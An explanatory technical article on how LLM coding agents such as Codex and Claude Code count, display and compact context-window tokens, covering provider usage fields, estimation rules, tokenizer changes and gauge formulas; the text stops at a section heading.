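# Context-window usage in LLM agents: how it is measured and shown, and when long context lowers accuracy

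## What is a context window, and what fills it when an agent works?

A context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that a language model such as Claude or GPT can handle in one call. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. A model's answer depends on what it learned in training and on the text in the window at that moment. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, compares the window to working memory.

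The limit matters most for agents. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task by reading files, running commands and reacting to the results, and all of that material goes into the same window. A full window can stop the work. Accuracy can also fall as the input grows, even while it still fits, which Anthropic calls context rot. People who work with agents therefore monitor context usage, the number of tokens now in the window or that number as a share of the window.

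The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may treat a short word such as "cat" as one token and break a long word into several. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens correspond to about 60 to 80 English words. A window of one million tokens can therefore hold roughly 600,000 to 800,000 English words.

Leading models now usually have a context window of about one million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that size for all four current Claude models (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5), with at most 128,000 tokens of output. Older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 have windows of 200,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* specifies a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the third-party site AI Toolbox lists a window of 1,048,576 tokens and a default output limit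 of 65,536. Google DeepMind's model card for an earlier release, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), gives similar figures of up to one million tokens for the window and 64,000 for output.

### Why the harness resends everything

A model's parameters don't change with use, so its only record of a conversation is the text in the prompt it receives with each call. The harness, the software around the model, builds each prompt, runs the tools and keeps the history.

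*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the old prompt and sends the whole thing again. Each model call is a step, and one user request can take hundreds of steps. When the user writes again, the harness adds the new message to the end of everything that came before, including the earlier tool calls and their output.

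OpenAI offers an option to store the history on its server, so the harness doesn't have to resend it with every request. Codex leaves this option off, mainly so that each request is self-contained and the tool works for customers who do not allow OpenAI to store their data. Turning it on would reduce network traffic but would not free any space in the context window, because the model can only use history that is in its input.

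Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and these thinking tokens take up room in the window. As of June 2026, Anthropic's interface kept the thinking in the history during a series of tool calls, then dropped it once the user sent a new message. Usage can therefore fall slightly between turns even if no one clears the context.

### One coding session, item by item

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and gives a token count for every item that enters the window. Anthropic marks the counts as illustrative, and real ones vary with the project and the length of its files, but the proportions are still instructive.

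About 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything. The system prompt, which contains the core instructions for the model's behaviour, takes up 4,200 of them. Another 1,800 come from the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of the team's conventions and build commands. The rest consists of 680 tokens of notes from earlier sessions, 450 of one-line descriptions of available skills (stored instructions for particular jobs), 320 of the user's personal preferences, 280 about the operating system and working folder, and 120 for the names of external tools. That last figure is low because Claude Code by default lists only the names and fetches a tool's full definition when a task needs it. Users can have it load the definitions at the start if they fit within 10% of the window. In a 200,000-token window, that could add as many as 20,000 tokens, more than twice the rest of the startup material.

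Then the user asks for a fix to a login bug, in 45 tokens. The table follows the window from there.

| What enters the window | Tokens added | Tokens now in the window |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Startup material | 7,850 | 7,850 |
| The user's request | 45 | 7,895 |
| Four file reads | 6,900 | 14,795 |
| Two sets of project rules that load with those files | 670 | 15,465 |
| Output of a text search | 600 | 16,065 |
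| The model's analysis, two edits, reports from an automatic formatter | 2,020 | 18,085 |
| Test output and a closing summary | 1,600 | 19,685 |
| A follow-up request | 40 | 19,725 |
| Launch of a subagent and its result | 500 | 20,225 |
| The model's answer to the follow-up | 1,200 | 21,425 |
| A command run by the user, and a skill for committing the code | 800 | 22,225 |

The length of the visible conversation is a poor guide to how full the context window is. The user's two typed requests take up 85 of the 22,225 tokens in the window. File reads are the largest item after the startup material, but the user sees only a line noting that the agent has read a file, while 2,400 tokens of its content go to the model. The items that appear in full on the screen total 3,665 tokens, about a sixth of what is in the window.

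The follow-up request launches a subagent, a second model session with its own window that returns only a short result to the main session. In the simulation, the subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files about session timeouts and returns 420 tokens. Including the 80 tokens that launch it, this adds 500 tokens to the main window. The subagent's own window reaches 9,890 tokens because it also needs a system prompt, a copy of the project instructions and a list of tools. The session as a whole therefore takes in more text than if the main model had read the files itself, but the files stay out of the main model's input at every later step.

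In Anthropic's simulation, the session's 22,225 tokens fill about 11% of a 200,000-token window. They would fill about 2% of the one-million-token window of the current Claude models.

### Tokens in the window, tokens processed and tokens billed

Because the harness resends the history, a session has a running total that grows much faster than the window fills. Suppose an agent makes twenty requests, and each is 10,000 tokens longer than the one before. The first holds 10,000 tokens and the last 200,000. Together they come to

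10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 10,000 × 210 = 2,100,000 tokens.

If the first request has *d* tokens and each later one is *d* tokens longer, *n* requests end with *n·d* tokens in the window and process *d·n(n+1)/2* in total. Doubling the number of requests doubles the tokens in the window but roughly quadruples the tokens processed. With *d* = 10,000, twenty requests end at 200,000 tokens and process 2.1 million, while forty end at 400,000 and process 8.2 million. A session total of 2.1 million can therefore come from a one-million-token window that was never more than a fifth full.

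The simulated session follows the same pattern on a small scale. If each tool call is a separate step, the login fix takes nine model calls. Their inputs total about 130,000 tokens, although the window contains fewer than 20,000 at the end.

The bill is another separate quantity because of the prompt cache, which is stored computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt. When a new request starts with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider reuses that computation and charges less for the repeated tokens. Agents benefit from this because each prompt is normally the previous prompt with something new added at the end. Bolin explains that when the cache works, the cost of running the model over a conversation grows linearly instead of quadratically.

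OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Astra show the size of the effect. A million input tokens cost $10 without the cache, $12.50 when the provider writes them to the cache, and $1 when it reads them back. For the twenty requests above, leaving out the price of the answers:

- Without a cache, 2.1 million tokens at $10 per million cost $21.
- With a cache that works every time, the provider writes 200,000 new tokens ($2.50) and reads back 1.9 million old ones ($1.90), for a total of $4.40.

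The last request holds 200,000 tokens in both cases. Cached tokens are cheaper but still occupy the window, so a low bill doesn't mean the context is short. The discount also differs between providers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model costs $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million for cache reads, a fortieth of the full price. OpenAI charges a tenth of the full price for cache reads.

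A cache hit requires an exact match from the first token onward, so switching models or changing the list of tools in the middle of a conversation breaks the match. Bolin reports that an early version of Codex's support for external tools caused misses just by listing the tools in an inconsistent order. If the last of the twenty requests missed the cache entirely, it would cost $2.50 instead of about $0.32, even though context-window usage would be the same.

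The fill level does affect the price in one case. Once a GPT-6 Astra prompt passes 272,000 input tokens, only about a quarter of the window, OpenAI charges double for input and one and a half times as much for output on the full request.

### What happens at the limit

Input and output share the window, so a long prompt can limit the length of the answer even when the prompt itself fits. A prompt of 950,000 tokens in a one-million-token window leaves 50,000 for thinking and the answer together, even if the model could otherwise write 128,000. On Claude 4.5 and later models, Anthropic's API accepts a request whose prompt and maximum output together exceed the window. If the window then fills up, generation stops and the response includes a code for the reason. Older Claude models by default return an error for such a request, without generating any text.

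A request fails if the prompt alone is too long. In the forum post *Gemini-robotics-er-1.6-preview input token limit doesn't match documentation*, a developer using Google's service reported an error message that gave a maximum of 131,072 input tokens, although the documentation listed 1,048,576. Published window sizes are usually right, but when they differ from the limit the service enforces, the enforced limit applies.

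Most harnesses act before either of these things happens, usually through compaction, which frees space in the window by replacing the earlier conversation with a summary. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold, and other agents have their own thresholds. Claude Code users can also trigger compaction with a command, as happens at the end of the simulated session. The session's 22,225 tokens shrink to about 9,125, of which 7,400 are startup material that loads again and 1,725 are the summary. Compaction doesn't shrink the startup material, so a project whose standing instructions are very long has a fuller window after each compaction.

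Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests, the main technical ideas, the files involved with important snippets, the errors and their fixes, and the open tasks. It leaves out full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning, so the model can still refer to a file it read earlier but no longer has the exact code. What happens to instructions depends on how they entered the window. Claude Code rereads the main project file from disk, so that file stays intact. Rules that apply only to certain folders are lost until the agent next opens a matching file, which can make the model seem to have forgotten them. Skills the user has already invoked come back, but Claude Code cuts each to 5,000 tokens and the total to 25,000, dropping the oldest first.

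OpenAI has been trying to avoid this loss. InfoQ (2026) reports that, with GPT-6 Astra, Codex gained an experimental mechanism that lets the agent keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for requirements, test results and tool outputs. The old material no longer takes up room in the current window, but the agent can retrieve parts of it when it needs the exact wording.

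## How are the tokens in the window counted?

A harness needs a token count to make decisions about a session's length, such as when to compact it, and can get one in four ways. From most to least precise, they are the usage figures that the provider returns after a call, the provider's counting endpoint, a local tokenizer, and the length of the text divided by four. The usage figures arrive only after the model has read the prompt, so coding agents such as Codex combine methods.

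### Usage figures after a call

The large providers return a usage record with each response. In an example from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the input has 75 tokens and the output has 1,186, for a total of 1,261. The output includes 1,024 reasoning tokens that the user never sees, which leaves 162 for the answer and its formatting. All 1,261 tokens occupy the window when the call ends.

The three main providers categorize these tokens differently. The table draws on OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* and Google's *Count tokens for Gemini models*. It also uses LangChain4j's *Class GoogleGenAiTokenUsage*, the reference page of a Java library that reads Google's token counts.

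| | OpenAI (Responses interface) | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main input field | `input_tokens` | `input_tokens` | `prompt_token_count` |
| Tokens read from or written to the prompt cache | Inside the input figure | In two separate fields | Inside the input figure |
| Reasoning tokens | Inside the output figure | Inside the output figure | In a separate field |

OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface calls the input and output counts `prompt_tokens` and `completion_tokens`. Google's total also includes a fourth item, the prompt tokens from tool use, which its input count leaves out.

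Anthropic's layout is the easiest to misread because `input_tokens` excludes tokens read from the cache. In one of Anthropic's examples, `input_tokens` is 303 and another 1,370 tokens are read from the cache, so the prompt has 1,673 tokens. A gauge based only on `input_tokens` would miss about four-fifths of them. In a long agent session, almost the whole prompt comes from the cache, so the same mistake could make a nearly full window look almost empty.

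OpenAI's output count covers every token the model generates, including those that mark where a message or tool call begins and ends. The count can therefore exceed the number of visible tokens even when the reasoning token count is zero.

Usage figures can also be wrong. In July 2026 a developer who runs chess games between language models started the forum thread *Gpt-5.6* with a response that reported 466,818 output tokens. The model's whole visible answer was the move "d1d4", and the reasoning field showed 21,064 tokens. GPT-5.6 returns its reasoning in chunks of roughly 512 tokens, and the users in the thread worked out that the counter seemed to add the running total again at every chunk. For *R* reasoning tokens in *k* equal chunks, the running totals sum to *R(k+1)/2*, so the reported output would be

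visible tokens + *R* + *R(k+1)/2*.

A second user's call fits this explanation exactly. It had 3,624 reasoning tokens in seven chunks and a four-token answer, and the service returned a count of 18,124, which equals 4 + 3,624 + 14,496. OpenAI's support staff escalated the report, but the explanation came from users.

The error affects measured context usage only in a program that adds the reported output to the input. In the chess example, such a program would have counted about 445,000 nonexistent tokens in the window. The input counts looked correct, so the next call's input count would have given the correct usage. One participant also found that the interface Codex uses did not seem to be affected.

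### The provider's counting endpoint

A counting endpoint is a service address that takes a normal model request and returns its number of input tokens without running the model. In the examples in Anthropic's *Token counting*, a one-line system prompt and a greeting come to 14 tokens, a question with one tool definition to 403, a question about an image to 1,028, and a request to summarise a PDF to 2,188.

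Anthropic's token-counting endpoint rejects some requests that the model itself would accept. It rejects almost all server tools, which are tools such as web search and code execution that run on Anthropic's side, and the MCP connector, which links the model to outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. For requests that use either, Anthropic points developers to the usage record after the call. The endpoint also doesn't accept images or documents as a web address or a reference to an uploaded file, so they must be included in the request itself.

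Even when a counting endpoint accepts a request, its count may differ slightly from the final one. Anthropic recommends its endpoint to "estimate" usage before sending a message. OpenOxide's *Token Budgeting*, design notes for a new coding agent that compare the source code of existing ones, puts the margin at 1–2% and adds that the count may include tokens that Anthropic's system inserts and does not bill. In an example from Google's *Counting tokens*, the endpoint returns 10 tokens for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog.", but the usage record after the call shows 11. OpenAI promises "the exact count the model will receive", including the formatting tokens that mark roles and message boundaries. Its endpoint also accepts images by web address and files by reference.

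An error of one or two percent in the token count rarely matters when the window is half full, but near the limit it can determine whether a request fits. In a million-token window, 1% is 10,000 tokens, about as much as a few long source files.

Anthropic charges nothing for counting and allows 5,000 to 20,000 counts a minute, depending on the customer's usage tier, but each count takes time. deepset warns that its *OpenAITokenCounter*, a component for OpenAI's endpoint, needs an API key and adds network delay, and it offers two local counters for cases where an estimate will do. An agent that counts before every step would make hundreds of extra requests over hundreds of steps. A count made beforehand also covers only the input, so the harness still has to leave room for an answer of unknown length.

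A token-counting endpoint may return only a rough estimate. Opper, a gateway to models from several companies, has one that accepts requests in Google's format. According to Opper's *Count Tokens*, the company has no Gemini tokenizer of its own there, so it divides the number of characters by four.

### A tokenizer on the user's machine

OpenAI publishes its tokenizers in a library called tiktoken, which turns text into tokens locally. The developer has to choose the encoding for the target model. Local counting works well for plain text, but a full request also contains message structure, tool definitions, images and files, and OpenAI warns that a local count handles these badly or not at all.

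Aider, an open-source coding agent, counts tokens this way through LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to many providers and picks a tokenizer for each model. OpenOxide calls Aider's count exact and ranks it the most accurate among the three open-source agents it compares. The count is exact only when LiteLLM has the right tokenizer for the model. Claude and Gemini don't split text by OpenAI's rules, as tiktoken does, so a tiktoken count of their prompts may be wrong.

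LiteLLM's proxy, a server between an application and the providers, used to return a tiktoken estimate whenever it could not use the provider's own count. It sent the estimate with a success code, so the application could not tell from the status code that the number was an estimate. Since version 1.108.0 the proxy returns an error instead because, according to LiteLLM's *Token Counting*, the estimate was very different from the correct count for some models.

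### Dividing by four

The simplest method needs only the length of the text. OpenAI gives the rule that one token is about four characters and limits it to English. Codex and OpenCode, another open-source coding agent, both use the number four, but in the versions that OpenOxide examined they divide different things:

- Codex divides the number of UTF-8 bytes by four and rounds up.
- OpenCode divides the number of characters by four and rounds to the nearest whole number.

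In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes, an English letter takes one byte, so the two rules agree on English prose and most code. A common Chinese character takes three bytes, so Codex counts it as 0.75 of a token and OpenCode as 0.25. For a file of 30,000 Chinese characters, Codex would estimate 22,500 tokens and OpenCode 7,500, so at least one estimate must be far off.

OpenCode uses its estimate to decide which old tool outputs to delete, and it keeps the most recent 40,000 estimated tokens. In Chinese text that is 160,000 characters, or 120,000 tokens by Codex's rule. With Chinese files, OpenCode may therefore keep far more old tool output in the window than the setting suggests.

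OpenOxide puts the error from dividing by four at 15–25% for non-English text, heavily punctuated code and base64 (binary data written as ordinary characters). For English code, it gives a typical range of 3.5 to 5 bytes per token with OpenAI's tokenizers, so the estimate can be from 12.5% too low to 25% too high. Opper gives an error of about 20% either way for English prose, which is easier to estimate. These are developers' round figures, so they are more useful for deciding how much slack to leave than as measurements.

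The providers' examples include both the text and its token count, so they allow a small check. In the table, the character counts cover the visible text. For the tool definition, the count covers its compact JSON form (JSON is the structured text format that tool definitions use).

| Example | Characters | Divided by four | Provider's count |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Google: the sentence about the fox | 44 | 11 | 10 before the call, 11 after |
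| Anthropic: system prompt and greeting | 32 | 8 | 14 |
| Anthropic: weather question and one tool | about 280 | about 70 | 403 |

The rule works well for the plain sentence. The six tokens it misses in the greeting are probably mostly message structure, and that overhead is negligible in a long prompt. No plausible tokenizer would turn the tool example's 280 characters of English and JSON into 403 tokens, so Anthropic's service evidently adds its own text when a request includes tools. A local count of the developer's text can't include those added tokens, however good the tokenizer.

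### A reported total plus an estimate

Between calls, a harness has an exact token count for the last request but not for what it has added since. Codex takes the total from the last usage record and adds an estimate for each newer item, calculated by dividing the byte length of the item's JSON by four.

Suppose the last response reported 82,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens. The agent then read a file whose JSON form is 24,000 bytes and ran tests whose output is 6,001 bytes.

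- Last reported total: 82,000 + 1,500 = 83,500
- File: 24,000 / 4 = 6,000
- Test output: 6,001 / 4 = 1,500.25, rounded up to 1,501
- Estimate for the window: 83,500 + 6,000 + 1,501 = 91,001

If the new items actually hold 25% more tokens than the rule predicts (9,376 instead of 7,501), the true level is 92,876 and the combined figure is only 2% too low. If Codex had estimated the whole conversation with the same error, it would have gotten about 74,300, which is 20% too low. The error also doesn't build up, because the next usage record replaces the estimate with a real count.

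A single very large item can still make the count wrong by more than Codex allows for. By default, Codex keeps 5% of the window free for such errors, which is 10,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window. A 400,000-byte log counts as 100,000 tokens under the rule, so if the real number is 125,000, the count is 25,000 too low. Codex reduces this risk by cutting the middle out of long tool outputs before it stores them.

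OpenCode compares only the token counts reported by the provider with the limit, and it doesn't check a prompt's size before sending it. If a large file is added after the last response, its tokens are therefore not counted before the next call, and the first sign that the prompt is too long may be an error. Aider counts the full prompt locally before each call and, if it is too long, asks the user whether to go ahead.

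### Images and tool definitions

The divide-by-four rule fails for images. A harness often puts a picture in the request as base64 text, which takes four characters for every three bytes of the file, and Codex used to count those characters like any other text. The programmer Simon Willison submitted a 3.7-megabyte screenshot to Anthropic's counting endpoint, which returned 1,578 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4,744 for Opus 4.7 (Willison, 2026, *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*). In base64 the same file has about 4.9 million characters, which the rule would count as 1.2 million tokens, more than the whole window of any current Claude model.

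In February 2026 the developer Eric Traut corrected the Codex estimate, according to the code repository of OpenAI's *Codex CLI* (2025). Codex now leaves out the base64 data of images and adds a fixed 340 bytes, or 85 tokens, for each such image. The error had appeared when outside tools returned images such as screenshots.

The new figure of 85 tokens is too low. OpenAI counts image tokens by size and level of detail, so no fixed number can be right for every image, and Willison's screenshot would use 19 to 56 times as many tokens with a Claude model. The change is still clearly an improvement, because an agent that counts a screenshot as filling the window will compact the session unnecessarily, while the new undercount is only a few thousand tokens and lasts until the next usage record arrives.

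Tool definitions are also hard to count because they enter the prompt through a separate part of the request, and the provider rewrites them into a form that the developer doesn't see. OpenAI's counting endpoint includes them, and Anthropic's includes them for tools that the developer defines and runs. For Anthropic's server tools, tokens from the definitions and from search results or program output appear only in the usage record after the call. An agent with many of these tools therefore can't get a reliable count until after the first call of a session.

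### Do reasoning tokens stay in the window?

Whether reasoning is still in the window a turn later depends on the provider, the model and sometimes the harness. (A turn is everything from one user message to the model's final answer, including the tool calls in between.)

Until November 2025, Codex subtracted reasoning tokens from the reported total. It stopped because reasoning is dropped only between turns, and Codex uses the figure during turns to decide whether to compact the conversation. The change is recorded in *Agent IDE* (2025), a modified copy of the Codex source code. The developer who made the change accepted that the figure would now be too high between turns, and expected Codex to start keeping reasoning for the whole conversation soon.

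The providers have since moved in that direction. The rule given earlier for Claude, that thinking is removed from the history at the next user message, now applies only to older models. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists these as the Opus models before 4.5, the Sonnet models before 4.6 and the Haiku models up to 4.5. All newer Claude models, including the current four, keep the thinking from every earlier turn, and it counts as input like the rest of the history. Developers who need the space can use an Anthropic setting that clears old thinking.

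By default, OpenAI drops the reasoning from earlier turns on models older than GPT-5.6 and keeps it on the GPT-5.6 family. Developers can choose between the two with the `reasoning.context` setting on models that support both, and the API reports the mode used in each response. The mode is worth checking because it can change the token count by tens of thousands between two sessions with the same text.

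Google gives the harness more control over how much earlier reasoning stays in the context. Gemini returns thought signatures, which are encrypted records of the model's reasoning. In *Thought signatures*, Google asks developers to send back all earlier signatures so that the model keeps its full context across turns. However, according to Google's *Thought Signatures*, the service checks only the current turn's signatures with Gemini 3, so a request without the older ones still goes through. Discarding them shortens the history but loses some of the model's earlier reasoning. The input token count of the next call shows the actual context size.

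Hidden reasoning is also hard to estimate locally. By default, the current Claude models return thinking blocks that contain an encrypted copy of the reasoning and no readable text. Where a summary is visible, its length is a poor guide to the number of reasoning tokens. Codex estimates the encrypted reasoning it receives from OpenAI by taking 75% of the length of the base64 text, which gives the number of bytes it encodes, and dividing by its usual four bytes per token. It therefore counts a block of 40,000 characters as 30,000 bytes, or 7,500 tokens.

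The token count can fall even when nobody has deleted anything, because some models can't read other models' reasoning and the service leaves it out. For example, switching from Claude Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 drops the earlier thinking, while switching in the opposite direction keeps it on Anthropic's own interface. OpenAI removes reasoning when a session moves to another model family or to a less capable model. From GPT-6.2 on, it also removes reasoning if the harness edits anything before it. Shortening an old tool output by 5,000 tokens may therefore reduce usage by much more, because the reasoning after that output is removed too.

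### The same text, 30% more tokens

Changing models can also raise the count when the text stays the same. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 that splits text into smaller pieces on average. The Fable and Mythos models use it too. Anthropic estimates that it produces roughly 30% more tokens than models before Opus 4.7 did, depending on the content. At that rate, a conversation of 80,000 tokens on Opus 4.6 becomes about 104,000 on Fable 5.2.

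When Opus 4.7 came out, Anthropic said the same text would take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as with Opus 4.6. Willison tested this with Opus 4.7's own system prompt and got 7,335 tokens, against 5,039 with the Opus 4.6 tokenizer. That is 1.46 times as many, above Anthropic's range. This is a single text, and a system prompt may well be unusual, but every session starts with one. Since the price per token hadn't changed, Willison expected the new model to cost around 40% more in practice. The screenshot's token count rose much more, from 1,578 to 4,744, because Opus 4.7 accepts images at a higher resolution.

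If the new tokenizer produces 30% more tokens for the same text, a million-token window holds as much text as about 770,000 tokens did under the old one. The divide-by-four rule also becomes less safe, because it gives the same estimate for both tokenizers. If a text had four characters per token before the change, it now has about 3.1, and the rule gives an estimate of 100,000 tokens when the model receives 130,000. A compaction threshold that a team chose for Opus 4.6 would trigger after about 23% less text on Fable 5.2.

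Token counts from different models therefore cannot be compared directly as measures of text length, whether they come from a gauge or an experiment. A 100,000-token test contains less text for one model than for another unless the researchers used the same text for both. To measure the difference for a particular workload, Anthropic advises sending the same request to the counting endpoint twice, once with the old model's name and once with the new one's, and comparing the results.

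## What does the percentage shown by a coding agent mean?

A coding agent's gauge divides a token count by a window size, and the agent's developers choose how to define both. The count may or may not include the model's latest answer, and the window may be the one the provider advertises or a smaller one that the harness enforces. Some gauges show the share used and others the share left. A reading of 50% can therefore mean 100,000 tokens in one session and 500,000 in another.

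### Claude Code: the share used

Anthropic's *Customize your status line* gives the formula behind Claude Code's percentage:

used = (uncached input + cache writes + cache reads) / window size

All three terms in the numerator come from the usage record of the latest model response. In Anthropic's example, the prompt had 8,500 uncached tokens, 5,000 written to the cache and 2,000 read from it, for a total of 15,500. That is 7.75% of a 200,000-token window, which Claude Code shows as 8%.

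The formula leaves out the 1,200 output tokens the model wrote in that example. Including them would still give 8%, but the omission matters after a long answer. Suppose a prompt has 100,000 tokens, the window holds a million, and the model writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning and text. The gauge shows 10%. At the next call, the harness sends that output back as part of the history, and the gauge rises to 13% even if the user has typed only a few words.

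Claude Code sets the window size to 200,000 tokens by default and to 1,000,000 for models with extended context, so one percentage point is either 2,000 or 10,000 tokens. Reading 6,000 tokens of source files raises the displayed percentage by three points in the smaller window but may not change it in the larger one.

The same data contains a warning flag, `exceeds_200k_tokens`, that follows a different rule. It is set when input and output tokens total more than 200,000, whatever the size of the window. A session with 196,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens in a million-token window sets the flag while the gauge shows 20%.

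### Empty and late readings

Claude Code has no usage record before the first response, so the percentage may be empty early in a session. The `/compact` command also empties the breakdown by token type until the next response arrives. Anthropic's sample scripts show a missing percentage as zero. A script that calculates the percentage from the breakdown and also treats missing values as zero will show 0% right after compaction, although in the simulated session described earlier, a 200,000-token window would still be about 5% full.

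The figure also lags while the agent works, because it is based on the latest response. If the agent has just run a test suite that printed 20,000 tokens, the figure doesn't include them until the model has read them and replied. Users can set Claude Code to redraw the display on a timer, but this doesn't update the count. Claude Code's `/context` command, which breaks the window down by category, can show a slightly different percentage. Anthropic attributes the difference to when Claude Code calculates each figure.

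### Codex: the share left

OpenAI's *Codex Manual* states only that Codex "monitors and reports the remaining space", but the source code is public and contains the calculation. It uses three quantities:

- *U* is the total in the latest usage record, including the output and the reasoning.
- *W* is the window that Codex allows for the model.
- *B* is a fixed baseline of 12,000 tokens.

When *U* is larger than *B*, the gauge shows

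left = (*W* − *U*) / (*W* − *B*).

Codex shows 100% left when *U* is no larger than *B*. The baseline covers material found in every session, such as the system prompt and tool instructions, plus room for the call that compacts the conversation. Codex subtracts it from both the window and the usage, so the percentage shows how much is left of the part that the user can influence. The baseline is 12,000 tokens in *codex-protocol 0.63.0*, published on docs.rs in late 2025, and was still 12,000 in the source code from February 2026.

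In July 2026 Codex allowed 258,400 tokens for GPT-5.6. For a session with 135,200 tokens in the window, the calculation is

(258,400 − 135,200) / (258,400 − 12,000) = 123,200 / 246,400 = 50% left.

Without the baseline, the percentage would be 123,200 / 258,400, or 47.7%. The difference between the two figures is *B*(*W* − *U*) / (*W*(*W* − *B*)). For this window, it is largest when the session has just passed the baseline, at 4.6 percentage points, and it shrinks to zero as the window fills.

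The number of tokens in a Codex session is *W* − (share left) × (*W* − *B*). At 20% left, a session with this window holds 258,400 − 49,280 = 209,120 tokens. A Claude Code session with a million-token window holds about 800,000 tokens at 80% used, even though that sounds the same as 20% left.

A single baseline can't fit every setup. The developer Daniel Vaughan lists typical startup token counts for Codex in his blog post *The Context Window Gap*. The system prompt takes about 5,000 tokens, and tool definitions take from 2,000 to more than 100,000, depending on how many outside services the user connects. With 100,000 tokens of definitions, the gauge would show about 62% left after the first short exchange. Newer versions of Codex avoid most of this with models that can look up a tool's definition when they need it.

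### Why Codex's formula changed in 2025

The change *feat: show number of tokens remaining in UI* introduced the gauge in June 2025. It calculated the percentage from a running sum of the tokens used. Because the harness resends the history with every call, that sum soon exceeds the number of tokens in the window. By August, the code used the count from the latest response instead.

In that version, the gauge dropped to about 97% as soon as the user sent anything, because the fixed instructions already occupied part of the window. To correct this cosmetic problem, *fix: exclude sysprompt etc from context left %* (ae, 2025) changed the formula to subtract a baseline, and in a test with the message "hi" the gauge fell only to 99%. Codex took the baseline from the number of cached tokens in the first response, assuming that the cached part of a first prompt was the fixed part.

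The assumption failed within weeks. According to *Agent IDE*, a developer replaced the cache-based value with a constant on 4 September 2025 because cache misses could make the baseline much too high. This makes the window look emptier than it is. For example, with 100,000 tokens used in a 272,000-token window, a baseline of 12,000 gives 66% left, while a mistaken baseline of 60,000 would give 81%.

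The same change corrected the size of GPT-5's window to 272,000 input tokens, with the remark "that's where 33% came from". The record contains no explanation of the 33%, but Codex may have been using GPT-5's full window of 400,000 tokens, which includes 128,000 for output. If so, the gauge would have shown (400,000 − 272,000) / (400,000 − 12,000), or about 33%, of the window still free when a session had reached the true input limit.

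### Which window is it a percentage of?

The denominator can be far from the advertised number, as it is for GPT-5.6. *Is GPT-5.6's Context 1.05M, 500K, or 400K?* (2026) lists seven figures that users had seen for this model, most of them sums or parts of the others. OpenAI advertises 1,050,000 tokens. After a change in July 2026, the limit in Codex was 400,000 tokens, with 272,000 for input and 128,000 reserved for output. Subtracting Codex's usual 5% margin from the input part left 258,400. The table applies each of these windows to the session with 135,200 tokens.

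| Denominator | Tokens | Share left |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Window advertised for the model | 1,050,000 | 87% |
| Codex's limit, input and output together | 400,000 | 66% |
| Input part of that limit | 272,000 | 50% |
| Input part less the 5% margin | 258,400 | 48% |
| The same, less the 12,000-token baseline (what Codex shows) | 246,400 | 50% |

The first two rows appear to leave more room because they count space that the conversation can't use, such as the tokens reserved for the answer. The last row also subtracts the baseline from the usage.

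The denominator can change during a project. Vaughan reports that until 13 July 2026 Codex allowed 372,000 input tokens for GPT-5.6, or 353,400 after the margin. OpenAI then cut this to 272,000 without notice, and Codex version 0.144.6 updated the built-in model data to match on 18 July. With no new tokens, the session in the table would have gone from 64% left to 50%, and a session with 240,000 tokens from 33% to 7%. Some users called the cut a "severe regression" in bug reports, and others complained that Codex now compacted their sessions too often.

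Vaughan defends the lower limit as sensible engineering for reasons of accuracy, cost and reliable summaries, and suspects that OpenAI is adjusting the trade-off from its servers. Pricing may be part of the explanation, since OpenAI charges more for GPT-5.6 requests above 272,000 input tokens, exactly the new limit.

Users can raise the limit with the `model_context_window` setting, listed in OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. git.halfakop.ru's *Commit Graph*, a mirror of Codex's change history, shows that since April 2026 Codex has capped this setting at the maximum recorded for the model. That is probably why Trilogy AI's *unlock codex 1m context*, a guide from August 2026, tells users to supply their own file of model data as well as set the window to 1,050,000. If Codex takes its usual 5% off, *W* becomes 997,500, and the session with 135,200 tokens shows 87% left instead of 50%.

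### When the agent compacts the conversation

Automatic compaction starts before a gauge reaches its end. In Codex the user can set a token limit for it, and otherwise the model's default applies. Since February 2026, according to *codex-protocol*, Codex has capped that limit at 90% of the window. For a window of 272,000 tokens the cap is 244,800, where the gauge shows about 6% left. If Codex takes the 90% from the smaller figure of 258,400, the cap is 232,560 and the gauge shows about 10% left. Vaughan gives a default threshold of about 200,000 tokens, which would correspond to 24% left.

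The ceiling can silently override a user's setting. *The 272K Tripwire* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends setting the compaction limit to 250,000 tokens to keep sessions below the price increase at 272,000. With a 272,000-token window, that setting is above the 90% ceiling, so Codex would compact earlier than the user asked.

Claude Code and OpenCode start compaction at different points. In early 2026, Anthropic's documentation put Claude Code's default at about 95% of capacity, or 190,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window, and described a setting to lower it. OpenCode's source code at that time subtracted the model's maximum output, up to 32,000 tokens, from the window, so with the full 32,000 subtracted, compaction in a 200,000-token window began at 168,000 tokens, or 84%. For models with a separate input limit, OpenCode instead kept up to 20,000 tokens free below that limit. Both tools have changed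 their rules before, so the current values are worth checking in the settings.

Compaction therefore usually happens before the gauge reaches 0% left. At 50% left, the Codex session above has 123,200 tokens before its window is full but at most 109,600 before compaction, or 64,800 if the compaction threshold is 200,000. Whether these thresholds are well placed depends on how accuracy changes with context length, which later sections cover.

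### Where the figure appears

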